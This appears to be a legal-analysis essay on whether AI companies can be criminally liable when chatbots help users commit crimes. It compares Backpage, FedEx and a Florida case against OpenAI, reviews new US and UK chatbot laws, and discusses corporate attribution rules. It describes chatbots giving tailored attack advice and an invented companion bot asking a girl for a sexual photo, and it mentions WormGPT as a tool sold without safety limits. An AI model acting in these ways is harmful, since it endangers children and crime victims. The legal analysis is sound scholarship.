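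According to the indictment, Backpage's staff removed explicit language and pictures from adverts before publishing them, and taught advertisers how to reword adverts that broke the site's rules. The company capped the number of reports it sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children, and it sought new customers when its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted three more officers, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, who was convicted only of a money-laundering offence. Although the evidence against the business was strong, the jury acquitted two lower-ranking operations managers.

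Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 for delivering controlled substances for online pharmacies that sold them to people who had only filled in a questionnaire. They alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had warned the company repeatedly, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning their owners had been arrested. Its rival UPS settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial before a judge without a jury.

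Four days into the trial, the Justice Department dropped the case against FedEx without giving a reason. The judge, Charles Breyer, had asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. He had also reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove that FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally. Because there was no judgment, the case is weak evidence of what the law is, though it suggests that such charges are hard to prove.

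Just Security compares the two cases on how specific the help was, whom it benefited, and whether the company had shaped its business around crime. The facts known so far allow the same comparison with ChatGPT.

| | Backpage | FedEx | ChatGPT in the Florida case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the help was | Staff edited individual adverts and coached advertisers | Ordinary delivery, with nothing added to help the pharmacies avoid the police | Answers written for one user's questions |
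| Whom it served | Largely people advertising illegal services | Illegal pharmacies got the same service as everyone else | Hundreds of millions of people, mostly with innocent aims |
| What the business was built around | Profit from prostitution adverts | Parcel delivery, with online pharmacies a small part | A general-purpose chatbot |

OpenAI looks like FedEx in the last two rows. It has so many users that some are certain to use its products for crime, but that use is not important to its business. If one in a million of 500 million users wanted help with a violent crime, there would be 500 of them. OpenAI would know that such users existed, but its business would not suffer if they all left.

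Other AI products would compare less well. In 2023 someone advertised a chatbot called WormGPT on hacking forums as a tool without the usual ethical limits, useful for writing fraudulent emails. A prosecutor could show the seller's intent from the advertising alone. The harder cases lie between these two. An example is an "uncensored" image generator whose owners discover that most of their paying customers use it to make illegal pictures, and then add features those customers have requested.

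### The Justice Department's statement on neutral tools

In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a digital assets conference that developers of "neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not be held responsible when someone else misuses them. "Merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime," he said. Just Security infers that the department is less likely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent.

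Galeotti's speech offers AI companies only limited reassurance. He was talking about cryptocurrency, although he added that the law is "technology neutral". The speech does not bind a court, a later administration or a state prosecutor such as Uthmeier. Galeotti also promised little that the law did not already provide, because a developer with no criminal intent cannot be an accomplice. Earlier the same month, a federal jury in New York had convicted a developer of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

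His example of an innocent developer was someone who contributes code to an open-source project. That person usually has no control over the code once others have it. OpenAI, by contrast, runs ChatGPT on its own computers, can quickly change its instructions and can close a user's account. This gives it many more opportunities to stop helping, so it is harder to say that its role ended when it finished the code.

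Galeotti did not define "neutral" either. A hammer is neutral because it works the same way whatever its owner intends, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on what the user has told it. Uthmeier relies on this difference.

### Whether a tailored answer is more like delivery or editing

According to MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026), Uthmeier said in September that "AI is not a silent tool" and argued that it picks the time and place and takes someone through the plan. In his civil case against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) similarly alleges that ChatGPT gave "bespoke advice" on weapons and tactics. It also describes a memory feature, introduced in 2024, that lets the chatbot use past conversations to tailor its replies to each user.

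This view has considerable merit. FedEx moved sealed boxes and did not help anyone decide what to put in them. A chatbot works on the substance of the request, and a user who needs a better answer can ask again and get one. To the user, that is much closer to what Backpage's staff did when they showed an advertiser how to fix an advert.

Using software to do the tailoring does not by itself protect a company from liability. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2017 that Backpage had used an automatic filter to delete incriminating words from adverts before publishing them. The filter could do this without an employee reading the advert, but it was still damaging evidence because people at Backpage had chosen which words to delete, and the obvious reason was to hide what the adverts were selling.

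Backpage's managers, however, set up their filter to help with a crime they knew about, whereas OpenAI's staff, as far as anyone has shown, built a system that tailors its answers for everybody. It would tell a student planning a bake sale when the union is busy, just as it told Ikner. Tailoring its answers is the ordinary service, as delivery was for FedEx. If tailoring alone proved a purpose to help, every chatbot company would be an accomplice to every crime its users planned with its chatbot.

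The answer Ikner received resembles Backpage's editing in how useful it was to him, but the people running OpenAI resemble those running FedEx in what they were trying to do. Accomplice liability depends on that purpose, so the defence has the better argument on the known facts. Tailoring still matters as evidence, because it rules out the excuse that the company merely carried somebody else's message and gives prosecutors a reason to ask who decided how the system should respond when a user reveals a violent plan.

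A company's reason for loosening a filter could affect whether it is an accomplice. Suppose a manager loosens a filter on questions about weapons because it keeps blocking hunters and novelists. The manager has accepted a risk, perhaps recklessly, but has no wish to help a murderer. Now suppose a manager loosens a filter on fraud because the company's data show that fraudsters buy the most expensive subscription and are cancelling it. The change to the software could be almost identical, but the second manager wants the fraudsters' business and is loosening the filter to keep it.

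The company's knowledge of a particular user would also matter. Before a shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account, and staff considered telling the police but the company decided not to, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Michigan Public. OpenAI had banned the account months before the attack, though the suspect opened another. Banning a user does not help them commit a crime, and failing to report a possible crime does not normally make anyone an accomplice.

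The case would be different if a reviewer read a conversation, understood that the user was planning an attack, and restored the user's account because he was a paying customer. If the chatbot then answered the user's next question, a prosecutor could point to an employee who knew about a specific plan and did something that allowed the help to continue. A reviewer who did not care whether the attack took place would closely resemble the gun-shop owner whom the Supreme Court declined to discuss in *Rosemond*. This possibility makes Florida's demand for OpenAI's policies on threats and police reports sensible, since those policies should show when a person at the company reads what a user has written.

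## Using laws written for chatbots

The older offences fail in the companion-app case largely because their drafters assumed a person would be at the keyboard. Many legislators are trying to write laws without that assumption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. Four laws and proposals define the crime differently. New Hampshire requires knowledge of an intent, while a bill in the US Senate would require only recklessness. Florida's attorney general wants to base liability on control of the AI system, and a new British offence depends on what a tool was made for.

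### New Hampshire's offence, phrase by phrase

New Hampshire's *House Bill 143* (2025) added chatbots to the state's child-endangerment offence from 1 January 2026. The offence applies to owners and operators of online services, including chatbot providers. A provider is guilty if it directs a communication to a child knowing that the communication is made with intent to "facilitate, encourage, offer, solicit, or recommend" sexually explicit conduct, the making of sexual images of such conduct, illegal drug or alcohol use, self-harm or suicide, or violent crime.

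This removes several obstacles that prosecutors face under the solicitation laws. The offender need not be an adult human or have a sexual motive, and the child need not comply. However, the message must be meant to get the child to do something "imminently", so sexual talk alone is not enough. A bot that asks a girl to send a sexual photograph now is covered. A bot that describes sex to her for weeks without asking for anything probably is not, and one that helps a boy plan his suicide for next month arguably is not either.

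The provider must have the required knowledge "at the time that they direct the communication to the child". A court would probably accept that a provider directs what its bot sends. A company could argue that it directs nothing, since its software answers whoever writes. But no chatbot provider writes its replies by hand, so on that reading the offence would almost never apply to the chatbot providers that the legislature named.

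The words "at the time" are harder for the prosecutor to satisfy, because nobody at the company is reading when the bot replies. The prosecutor's best answer is that a product head who read the test results in March still knows them in June, when the bot writes to the girl. But the test results show how often the bot fails, whereas the statute requires knowledge about a particular communication.

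It is also unclear whose intent the legislature meant, because a communication that "is made with the intent" could be made by several candidates.

If the intent is the provider's own, the word "knows" is redundant, since people generally know what they intend. A company that carelessly launched a faulty bot would not be guilty. This reading is also hard to reconcile with an older paragraph of the same statute, the New Hampshire General Court's *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent*, which makes it a class B felony to solicit a child under 16 to engage in sexual activity in order to create an image. The chatbot offence is only a misdemeanour, so the legislature would have written a lesser offence for companies that deliberately did something already punishable as a felony.

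The intent could instead belong to a user. Some companion apps let people design their own characters. If a man designs one to coax photographs out of children and the operator finds out, the operator knows about someone else's intent. This reading fits the law's grammar best, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that nobody set up to do harm.

Finally, the intent could be the bot's, judged by the evident purpose of the message. This reading would do the most to close the gap, and it is quite possibly what the legislators had in mind. New Hampshire's criminal code slightly supports it, because judges must read offences according to the "fair import" of their terms and not strictly. The defence would reply that intent is one of the most familiar words in criminal law and means a person's state of mind, and that the legislature could have written "a communication that solicits" if it had wanted courts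 to judge the text.

In the companion-app case, a charge based on the launch would probably fail. The company is a chatbot provider, and a request for a sexual photograph is on the list. But the product head knew only a failure rate, and no human intended the request. The charge would be stronger if a moderator had shown the product head the girl's conversation and the bot had then asked her again. Even then, the court would have to accept the bot's apparent aim as intent.

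### General assistants and video games

The statute lists chat programs, language-model bots, "character AI" and other applications, then adds "the sole purpose of which is to provide responsive open-ended generative communication". A companion app easily meets this description. A general assistant that also searches the web, edits spreadsheets and runs code may not, so the provider of a product like ChatGPT could argue that the statute doesn't cover it, while a small companion company could not.

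A prosecutor could answer that the restriction applies only to "other computer application", the last item on the list. But a comma precedes "the sole purpose", and courts often take such a comma to mean that the restriction applies to every item. The prosecutor could also argue that the list merely gives examples of the "Internet service" mentioned earlier in the sentence, or that writing code for a user is generative communication. A court might well be receptive to these arguments, since on the narrowest reading a company could escape the offence by adding a calendar feature to its companion chatbot.

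One of the two exemptions protects cloud, telecommunications and information services when they provide content that another person created or supplied. The federal definition of an information service includes offering a capability for generating information, which fits a chatbot fairly well. A company that runs its own model would still struggle to use the exemption, because the chatbot is not another person. An app developer that rents its model from a larger company might try to argue that the larger company created the content.

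The other exemption covers any product with an AI character that is "integral or incidental" to a video game, a film, a television or streaming programme, or something similarly interactive. The word "incidental" makes this very broad, because the chat need not matter to the game. The character also doesn't have to stick to the game's subject. If a character in a children's game asked a player for a sexual photograph, the chatbot offence would not apply to the studio even if it knew, though the older felony might still apply if someone at the studio intended the request.

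Sewell Setzer's case shows how arbitrary the exemption's limits could be. He talked to characters from *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, where the conversations were the product and not an accessory to a programme, so the exemption might not have applied. A streaming company that offered the same characters alongside the show would have a much stronger claim to it. Companies could also add points and levels to companion apps and call them games. They have reason to lobby over such wording, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state chatbot rules.

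### The civil action

House Bill 143 also created a civil claim, set out in the New Hampshire General Court's *Enforcement Action for Solicitation of Children Through Responsive Generative Communication*. The claim repeats the wording on knowledge and intent, so it raises the same questions about what that wording means, but the standard of proof is lower.

Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company in writing of each alleged violation and the facts behind it. The company then has 90 days to give satisfactory assurances that it has cured the violations and taken adequate steps to prevent more. If it does, the attorney general cannot sue over them. Otherwise the company owes damages for the harm it caused, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation. If each of the 70 failures in 10,000 conversations estimated earlier for the companion app were a violation, the company would owe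 at least $70,000, which is not much for a large AI company.

The bill's title refers to a "private right of action", and the section makes the company liable to the child or a parent. But it also gives the attorney general the "sole right of action", so a mother in Megan Garcia's position could not bring the claim herself.

The criminal offence has no such grace period, and the civil notice could help a prosecutor. A company that has received a letter describing what its bot asked particular children to do can hardly deny knowing about the problem. If the bot then sends similar messages to the same children, the company would have much less room to dispute knowledge, but it could still dispute intent.

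### Recklessness in the GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, avoids most of these difficulties by prohibiting the launch itself. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the bill in October 2025. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May, as the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor records, and there were no reports of a floor vote by early December.

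The committee's version would make it a crime to offer a chatbot to the public "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or erotically describes or simulates such conduct to them. A separate offence would cover chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors into suicide, self-injury or violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison sentence.

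People at the company decide to offer the chatbot, and they can know the test results when they do. They also keep offering it after the launch, so what they learn later counts too. The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone knew about a particular child or wanted the bot to misbehave. This largely solves the problems of timing and knowledge that defeat the other charges.

In the companion-app case, the product head had read the test results and launched the bot without the filter, which is strong evidence of reckless disregard. The prosecutor would still have to check which failures involved "sexually explicit conduct", which federal law limits to certain sexual acts and displays. Romantic talk does not qualify, and mild innuendo probably does not either.

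The bot's request for a photograph is harder to charge under the new version of the bill than under the original. Hawley's first draft covered chatbots that posed a risk of soliciting minors to create or send sexual images, but the committee removed that language. If the girl sent a sexual picture, the prosecutor could argue that the bot had engaged her in sexually explicit conduct, but a request she refused is probably not enough on its own. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors* describes the bill as making it a crime for AI companions to knowingly ask children for sexual content, which fits the first draft better than the new version.

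The committee also changed the offence to cover a chatbot that "engages" in misconduct rather than one that "poses a risk" of it, but did not say how often the chatbot must do so. Suppose a careful company installs the best available filter and reduces failures to one in 10,000 conversations. It should still expect about 100 failures in a million conversations with minors, and it will know this from its own tests. The company is not reckless, because it has taken sensible precautions. But the offence also applies to a company that acts "knowing" that its chatbot engages in misconduct, and the text makes no exception for a low failure rate. A court could avoid holding the company liable by reading "engages" to mean what the chatbot ordinarily does. Otherwise, the company's safest course would be to keep minors out.

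The size of the fine is uncertain for a similar reason. If launching the chatbot is a single offence, the maximum fine is $250,000. If every failed conversation is a separate offence, 70 of them could lead to fines of up to $17.5 million. The first interpretation fits the text better because the law forbids making the chatbot available, but $250,000 is a rather small penalty for a successful app.

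### Control in the Florida proposal

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, would go further than recklessness. In September 2026, while investigating OpenAI, he proposed making companies criminally liable when their AI systems take part in crimes. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* says the proposal would cover businesses that own, control or distribute a system, including those with practical control over its design, training, development or safety settings. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. Uthmeier would also let courts suspend a company's activity in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The next regular legislative session starts in March.

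According to Espy and WLRN, the bill did not yet exist when Uthmeier announced it. There were no reports of a filed text by early December. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that his office did not specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. That omission could be the most important feature of the proposal. If the final bill requires knowledge, it may add little to existing law. If it requires only control, a company could be guilty even if it did everything reasonable to prevent the crime.

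A control test would be easy to meet in the companion-app case, because one company trained the model, wrote the policy and chose the filter. In other cases, the test could cover several companies. If one business trains a model, another builds the app and a third sells it through an app store, all three arguably own, control or distribute the system.

The difficulty is that in the companion-app case there may be no crime for the bot to take part in, because nobody had the state of mind that solicitation requires. By contrast, a user who carries out a shooting with a chatbot's help has committed a crime. Uthmeier's remark that "a chatbot cannot be charged" but the corporation can does not settle whether there was a crime. The drafters would have to say, for example, that a bot's words count as solicitation whenever the same words would be solicitation from an adult who understood them. A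 company could then be convicted on the transcript alone, without evidence about the test results or the missing filter.

### Britain's offence for image generators

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence in England and Wales of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years. The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but section 72 still had no start date in July.

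The British offence most obviously applies to someone who modifies an ordinary image model to produce abuse images, as prosecutors say Steven Anderegg did in the American case. A prosecutor could charge the modification without connecting it to any particular image. Someone who supplied the modified model would have to prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was, which leaves them worse off than under most of the American laws.

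A general-purpose image generator is different, because it can produce illegal images without having been made for that purpose. The words "for use for" probably mean that the ability alone is not enough. If it were, the supplier of almost any powerful image model would need the defence, and a supplier whose testers had found that the model could produce illegal images could not use it. But the Act does not say whether an illegal use must be a tool's main purpose or can be one of several. This matters for an "uncensored" generator whose owners know that many of their customers want illegal images.

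The companion app in the invented case writes text, so the offence could apply to it only through the word "facilitating". A sexual photograph that a girl takes of herself is an indecent photograph of a child, and a bot built to obtain such photographs would arguably be a tool for facilitating their creation. But the company built its bot as an artificial friend, and a failure in 12% of tests does not change what the bot was made for. The charge would therefore fail, although the offence could apply to a criminal who adapted a companion bot to collect such photographs from children.

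Directors, managers and similar officers of a company that commits the offence are also guilty if they consented to it or connived in it. Carelessly ignoring a memo would not normally count as consent. Websites that host models for their users are protected as long as they do not know that a model is an abuse-image generator and remove it promptly once they find out.

| Law or proposal | Position in late 2026 | What the company must have done | What the prosecutor must prove about its state of mind |
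|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | In force | Directed a message to a child | Knowledge that the message was made with a forbidden intent |
| GUARD Act | Awaiting a Senate vote | Offered a chatbot that behaves in a forbidden way | Knowledge or recklessness about that behaviour |
| Florida | Proposed, with no published text | Owned, controlled or distributed a system that took part in a crime | Not specified |
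| England and Wales | Passed, not in force in July | Made, adapted, possessed or supplied an abuse-image tool | Mostly shown by what the tool was made for; suppliers can prove innocent ignorance |

### Over-blocking and fair notice

Critics worry that companies will respond to laws like these by refusing harmless conversations or shutting out young people. The digital-rights group Public Knowledge argued in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that the first GUARD Act would effectively stop anyone under 18 from using chatbots and deprive them of the educational benefits. It said companies could then operate freely as long as they kept children out.

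That was somewhat overstated, since the draft banned minors only from AI companions. But it required every chatbot to check its users' ages, and it defined a companion loosely enough to cover a general assistant designed to chat in a friendly way. The committee's version requires age checks only for companions, which it defines as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It also added the word "erotically" to the offence, so a factual answer to a teenager's question about contraception is much less likely to be a crime. These changes answer a good part of the objection, but they don't address the case where a company knows its well-filtered bot will occasionally fail. The Record also reported that civil-liberties groups considered the bill's language overly broad.

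Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy age verification, content restrictions and outright bans from social-media regulation, where they have not worked. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This argument is stronger against the GUARD Act's ban on companions for minors than against its criminal offences, which do aim at documented harms. Hawley's office defends the whole bill as protection from sexual abuse, encouragement to self-harm and emotional companions, and says that parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote.

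A separate concern is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. New Hampshire's statute does not meet that standard well when a provider cannot tell whose intent matters or whether a general assistant is covered. Florida's proposal is worse so far, because a company cannot comply by exercising control more carefully. A developer that improves its filters has still designed the model. Uthmeier replies that companies design, control and "significantly profit from" their chatbots, and that he is not proposing a ban on AI. That is a reasonable case for making companies pay for harm, but they still wouldn't know what they have to do to avoid a conviction.

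A fairer offence would combine the GUARD Act's focus on the launch with a specified duty, such as using an effective filter that the company has already tested. The product head in the companion-app case would have known exactly what the law required and would have breached it. A company that used the filter would not be in breach if it still had one failure in 10,000 conversations.

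## Deciding whose state of mind counts as the company's

Even a law like the GUARD Act, which prohibits the launch of a dangerous chatbot, requires proof that the company knew or recklessly disregarded certain facts. A company has no mind of its own, so courts use attribution rules to decide whose knowledge and purposes count as the company's.

The choice of rule can decide a case. In the companion-app case, the product head had read the test results, the safety lead had asked for a delay, and someone else had approved the worked example in the behaviour policy.

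| Rule | Where it applies | Whose state of mind counts |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | US federal courts | Any employee acting within the job and partly for the company's benefit |
| High managerial agent | Model Penal Code, for most serious offences | The board, and managers senior enough to represent company policy |
| Identification doctrine | English common law | The few people who are the company's directing mind |
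| Senior-manager rule | UK, for all offences since 29 June 2026 | Managers with a significant role in a substantial part of the business |
| Collective knowledge | Some US federal courts | Different employees' knowledge, added together |
| Corporate culture | Australian federal criminal law | The company itself, judged partly by its attitudes, policies and practices |
| Systems intentionality | A theory that Australian judges have discussed | The company itself, judged by the systems it adopts and keeps |

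### Any employee acting for the company

The US federal rule began with the Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit, but its traffic managers agreed to refund five cents of this so that a Detroit dealer would not switch to shipping by water. Such rebates were a federal crime. A jury convicted both the railroad, which was fined $108,000, and its assistant traffic manager, who was fined $6,000.

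The railroad objected that the fine punished innocent shareholders, and that its board had not authorised a crime and could not lawfully have done so. The Court answered that companies already had to pay damages for what their staff did at work, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". It saw no good reason against attributing to a company "the knowledge and purposes" of agents acting within their authority. It also had a practical reason, since the railroads profited from the rebates and punishing only individuals had not stopped the practice.

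Later courts could have confined that decision to railroads, because the statute in the case expressly said that an employee's act counted as the railroad's. They instead based a general federal rule on it, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"). Under this rule, a company is criminally liable for an offence that an employee, even a quite junior one, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

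A company cannot avoid the rule just by telling its staff to obey the law. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, wanted to fund an association to attract conventions. They asked their suppliers for contributions and agreed to buy less from those who did not pay, which broke antitrust law. One hotel company, Western International, argued that its purchasing agent had joined the boycott against orders. Its president testified that the boycott violated company policy, and the local manager had twice told the agent to stay out of it. The agent admitted threatening a supplier anyway, out of personal annoyance.

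The court upheld the company's conviction. It held that general instructions were no defence unless the company enforced them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". Employees under pressure to make money are unlikely to take a general instruction seriously if obeying it costs the company profit. The court also let the jury consider the manager's conduct against the company, even though he had been acquitted.

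*Hilton* does not settle how much a policy matters for every offence. The court tied its holding to antitrust law, which mostly requires no specific intent, and observed that courts impose this kind of liability more readily under such statutes. A company accused of enticement could therefore argue that its case is different, but the argument would be weak because *New York Central* concerned an intentional offence.

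In the companion-app case, launching the app was part of the product head's job, and leaving out the filter kept people using it. Both conditions of respondeat superior are easy to meet, so if the product head committed an offence of recklessness, the company did too. The behaviour policy's ban on sexual content with minors would be a poor defence, because the company chose to launch without a filter that would have prevented most of the failures and so did not enforce the ban in proportion to the risk.

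However, respondeat superior only attributes to a company a state of mind that someone there already has. No one at the company, including the product head, wanted a photograph of a child, so the rule gives the company no such purpose. *Hilton* doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns whether a company can excuse itself after an employee has committed the offence, and failing to enforce a policy is not itself an offence.

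### Only senior people

The Model Penal Code makes it harder to hold a company responsible for its junior staff. Under section 2.07, an ordinary employee's offence is enough to make the company liable if the offence is minor or if the legislature plainly meant to cover companies. Otherwise the board or a "high managerial agent" must have authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. Such an agent is an officer, or someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent the company's policy. Where an ordinary employee's offence is enough, the company can usually defend itself by showing that the supervising manager took proper care to prevent it. Federal law has no general defence of this kind, although a good compliance programme can reduce a company's sentence.

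A product head who can overrule the safety team and launch the company's main product is very likely a high managerial agent, but a moderator is not. So the Code would probably attribute the launch decision to the company, but not a moderator's decision to ignore a child's conversation, unless someone more senior recklessly tolerated it.

English common law was narrower still. In the leading case, the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop in Northwich had displayed a poster offering washing powder for 2s. 11d., but the reduced packets had sold out and a pensioner had to pay 3s. 11d. The misleading poster was an offence, but Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company had taken reasonable precautions.

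The store manager had failed to check the shelves, although he had recorded that all the special offers were fine. A branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board ranked above him. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that he was "another person" and not the company, and that Tesco had set up a proper system of supervision.

Under this identification doctrine, a company has a guilty mind only if someone who counts as its directing mind has one. The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* says that, in practice, this means a small number of directors and senior managers. The rule could produce odd results. Fieldfisher's *Reform of the law on corporate criminal liability* describes a prosecution of Barclays in which the High Court ruled that even the chief executive and chief financial officer were not the bank's directing mind, because they lacked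 authority to bind it on the relevant issue.

The doctrine also favoured large companies. A founder of a two-person start-up probably makes the launch decision personally, while in a company with 20,000 staff, someone several levels below the board may make it. Within weeks of the *Tesco* ruling, a member of parliament complained that nobody had expected a large company to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers", according to Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary debates. The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened consumers' protection and proposed no change.

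### The United Kingdom's senior-manager rule

Half a century later, the British Parliament widened the group of people whose crimes count as the company's. The change took effect on 26 December 2023 for economic crimes and on 29 June 2026 for every offence, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* (2026). Parliament did not copy the American rule, which the Law Commission had rejected in its 2022 options paper, as Macfarlanes' *Corporate criminal liability* reports.

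Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is an individual, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how that is done. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests that the definition could include heads of business divisions and senior project managers, depending on the company's structure.

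This is broader than the American rule because the manager need not have meant to benefit the company, so a company could in theory be guilty of a fraud in which a manager stole the company's money. As in the United States, good prevention procedures are no defence, though prosecutors may consider them when deciding whether a case is in the public interest. It is too early to say how courts will read the definition, because nobody had brought a case under the 2023 version by May 2026, according to Slaughter and May.

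If the companion app is the company's main product, the product head is almost certainly a senior manager. If the company also runs a search engine, a cloud business and 40 other apps, its lawyers could argue that one companion app is not a substantial part of its activities. This brings back some of the advantage that large companies had under *Tesco*.

Section 250 could remove one obstacle to prosecuting the company. The English offence of sexual communication with a child applies only to people aged 18 or over, which made it awkward to charge a company directly. Under section 250, if the prosecutor shows that an adult manager committed the offence, the company commits it too. But the manager must have committed every element of the offence, and the product head was not seeking sexual gratification, so there is no offence to attribute to the company and the charge still fails.

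An American developer might also ask whether the rule applies to it. The Act covers foreign companies, but not if all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. If the product head approved the launch in California and the bot wrote to a girl in Leeds, the prosecutor would argue that part of the conduct happened in Leeds, while the defence would argue that the product head's conduct ended in California.

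### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes one employee knows about the danger and another makes the decision. Suppose the moderator who reads the girl's conversation tells nobody. The next day the product head, who has never heard of her, decides to keep the bot running, and it sends her more sexual messages. The prosecutor would like to combine the moderator's knowledge with the product head's decision.

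The main authority for combining what different employees know and attributing it to the company is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a customer withdrew more than that on 31 occasions by cashing two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the whole reporting requirement if one employee knew one part of it, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest.

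The appeal court approved that instruction. It thought that large companies, which divide their work into small pieces, should not escape liability because they had divided their knowledge in the same way. The offence also required wilfulness, which the court considered separately. A jury could find wilfulness in the employees' knowledge or in what LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* calls the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

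The facts suited the theory unusually well. The law required the bank itself to report, and the bank broke the law by failing to do so. The missing inference was also simple, since anyone who saw the cheques and knew the $10,000 limit would have realised that a report was due.

Other courts have been less willing to combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The federal appeals court in Washington set aside the verdict on the false claims because the instructions let the jury find that the company had knowledge by combining innocent pieces of information held by employees who might never have spoken to each other. This was a civil case, and if combining employees' knowledge is not enough to make a company pay damages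 for knowingly making a false claim, it is hard to see why it should be enough to convict the company of a crime.

*Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010) is closer to a chatbot case because it concerned recklessness and a vulnerable person. An elderly resident of a Massachusetts nursing home was supposed to wear a device that would stop her from wandering outside. Because of a series of staff mistakes, she was not wearing it when she left in her wheelchair, fell down the front steps and died. Prosecutors wanted to combine what several employees had known and done. The state's highest court held that the carelessness of several employees could not be added up to make the company reckless, and that the company could be guilty of manslaughter only if at least one employee was.

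AI companies divide up their knowledge as well. Suppose a tester estimates that the bot fails in 0.7% of real conversations with minors, and a marketing analyst knows that minors have 10,000 conversations with it each month. Together, the figures imply about 70 failures a month, but nobody combines them. Under *Bank of New England*, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew children were receiving sexual messages every day. Under *Life Care*, the company was reckless only if a single employee was aware of the danger and went ahead. The *Life Care* rule is fairer to the staff but rewards a company for keeping its testers away from its analysts. Wilful blindness covers part of this problem, if someone separated the teams to avoid finding out.

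Employees' collective knowledge cannot establish that a company had a purpose. One employee knows that the girl is 13, another knows what the bot tends to write, and a third knows that the filter is off. Someone who knew all three facts would have seen the danger but would not necessarily have wanted the harm, and none of the three employees aims to get a photograph from her. So even a court that follows *Bank of New England* should not convict the company of producing child-abuse images under section 2251(a), which requires a purpose of producing an image.

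### Australia's corporate-culture rule

Australian law lets prosecutors prove a company's fault without finding a guilty employee. Under the federal Criminal Code, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness an offence requires if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The prosecutor can prove this by showing that the board or a high managerial agent took part in the offence or permitted it. The prosecutor can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or in the relevant part of it.

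The companion-app company would be vulnerable under this test. Its policy included an example that approved romantic talk with a minor, and its managers launched the product over the safety lead's objection to protect usage. If the company normally settled such disputes that way, the prosecutor could argue that it had a practice of tolerating harm to children when safety measures would reduce usage. The evidence of a culture would be weaker if the prosecutor could show only this one launch decision.

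The last option, failing to maintain a culture of compliance, is the most controversial. It lets a court treat a company as having intended an offence because the company did too little to discourage it, which looks more like negligence than intent. The Code already has a separate rule for negligence, which lets a court add up the conduct of any number of employees. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, so there is little case law on how serious the failure must be.

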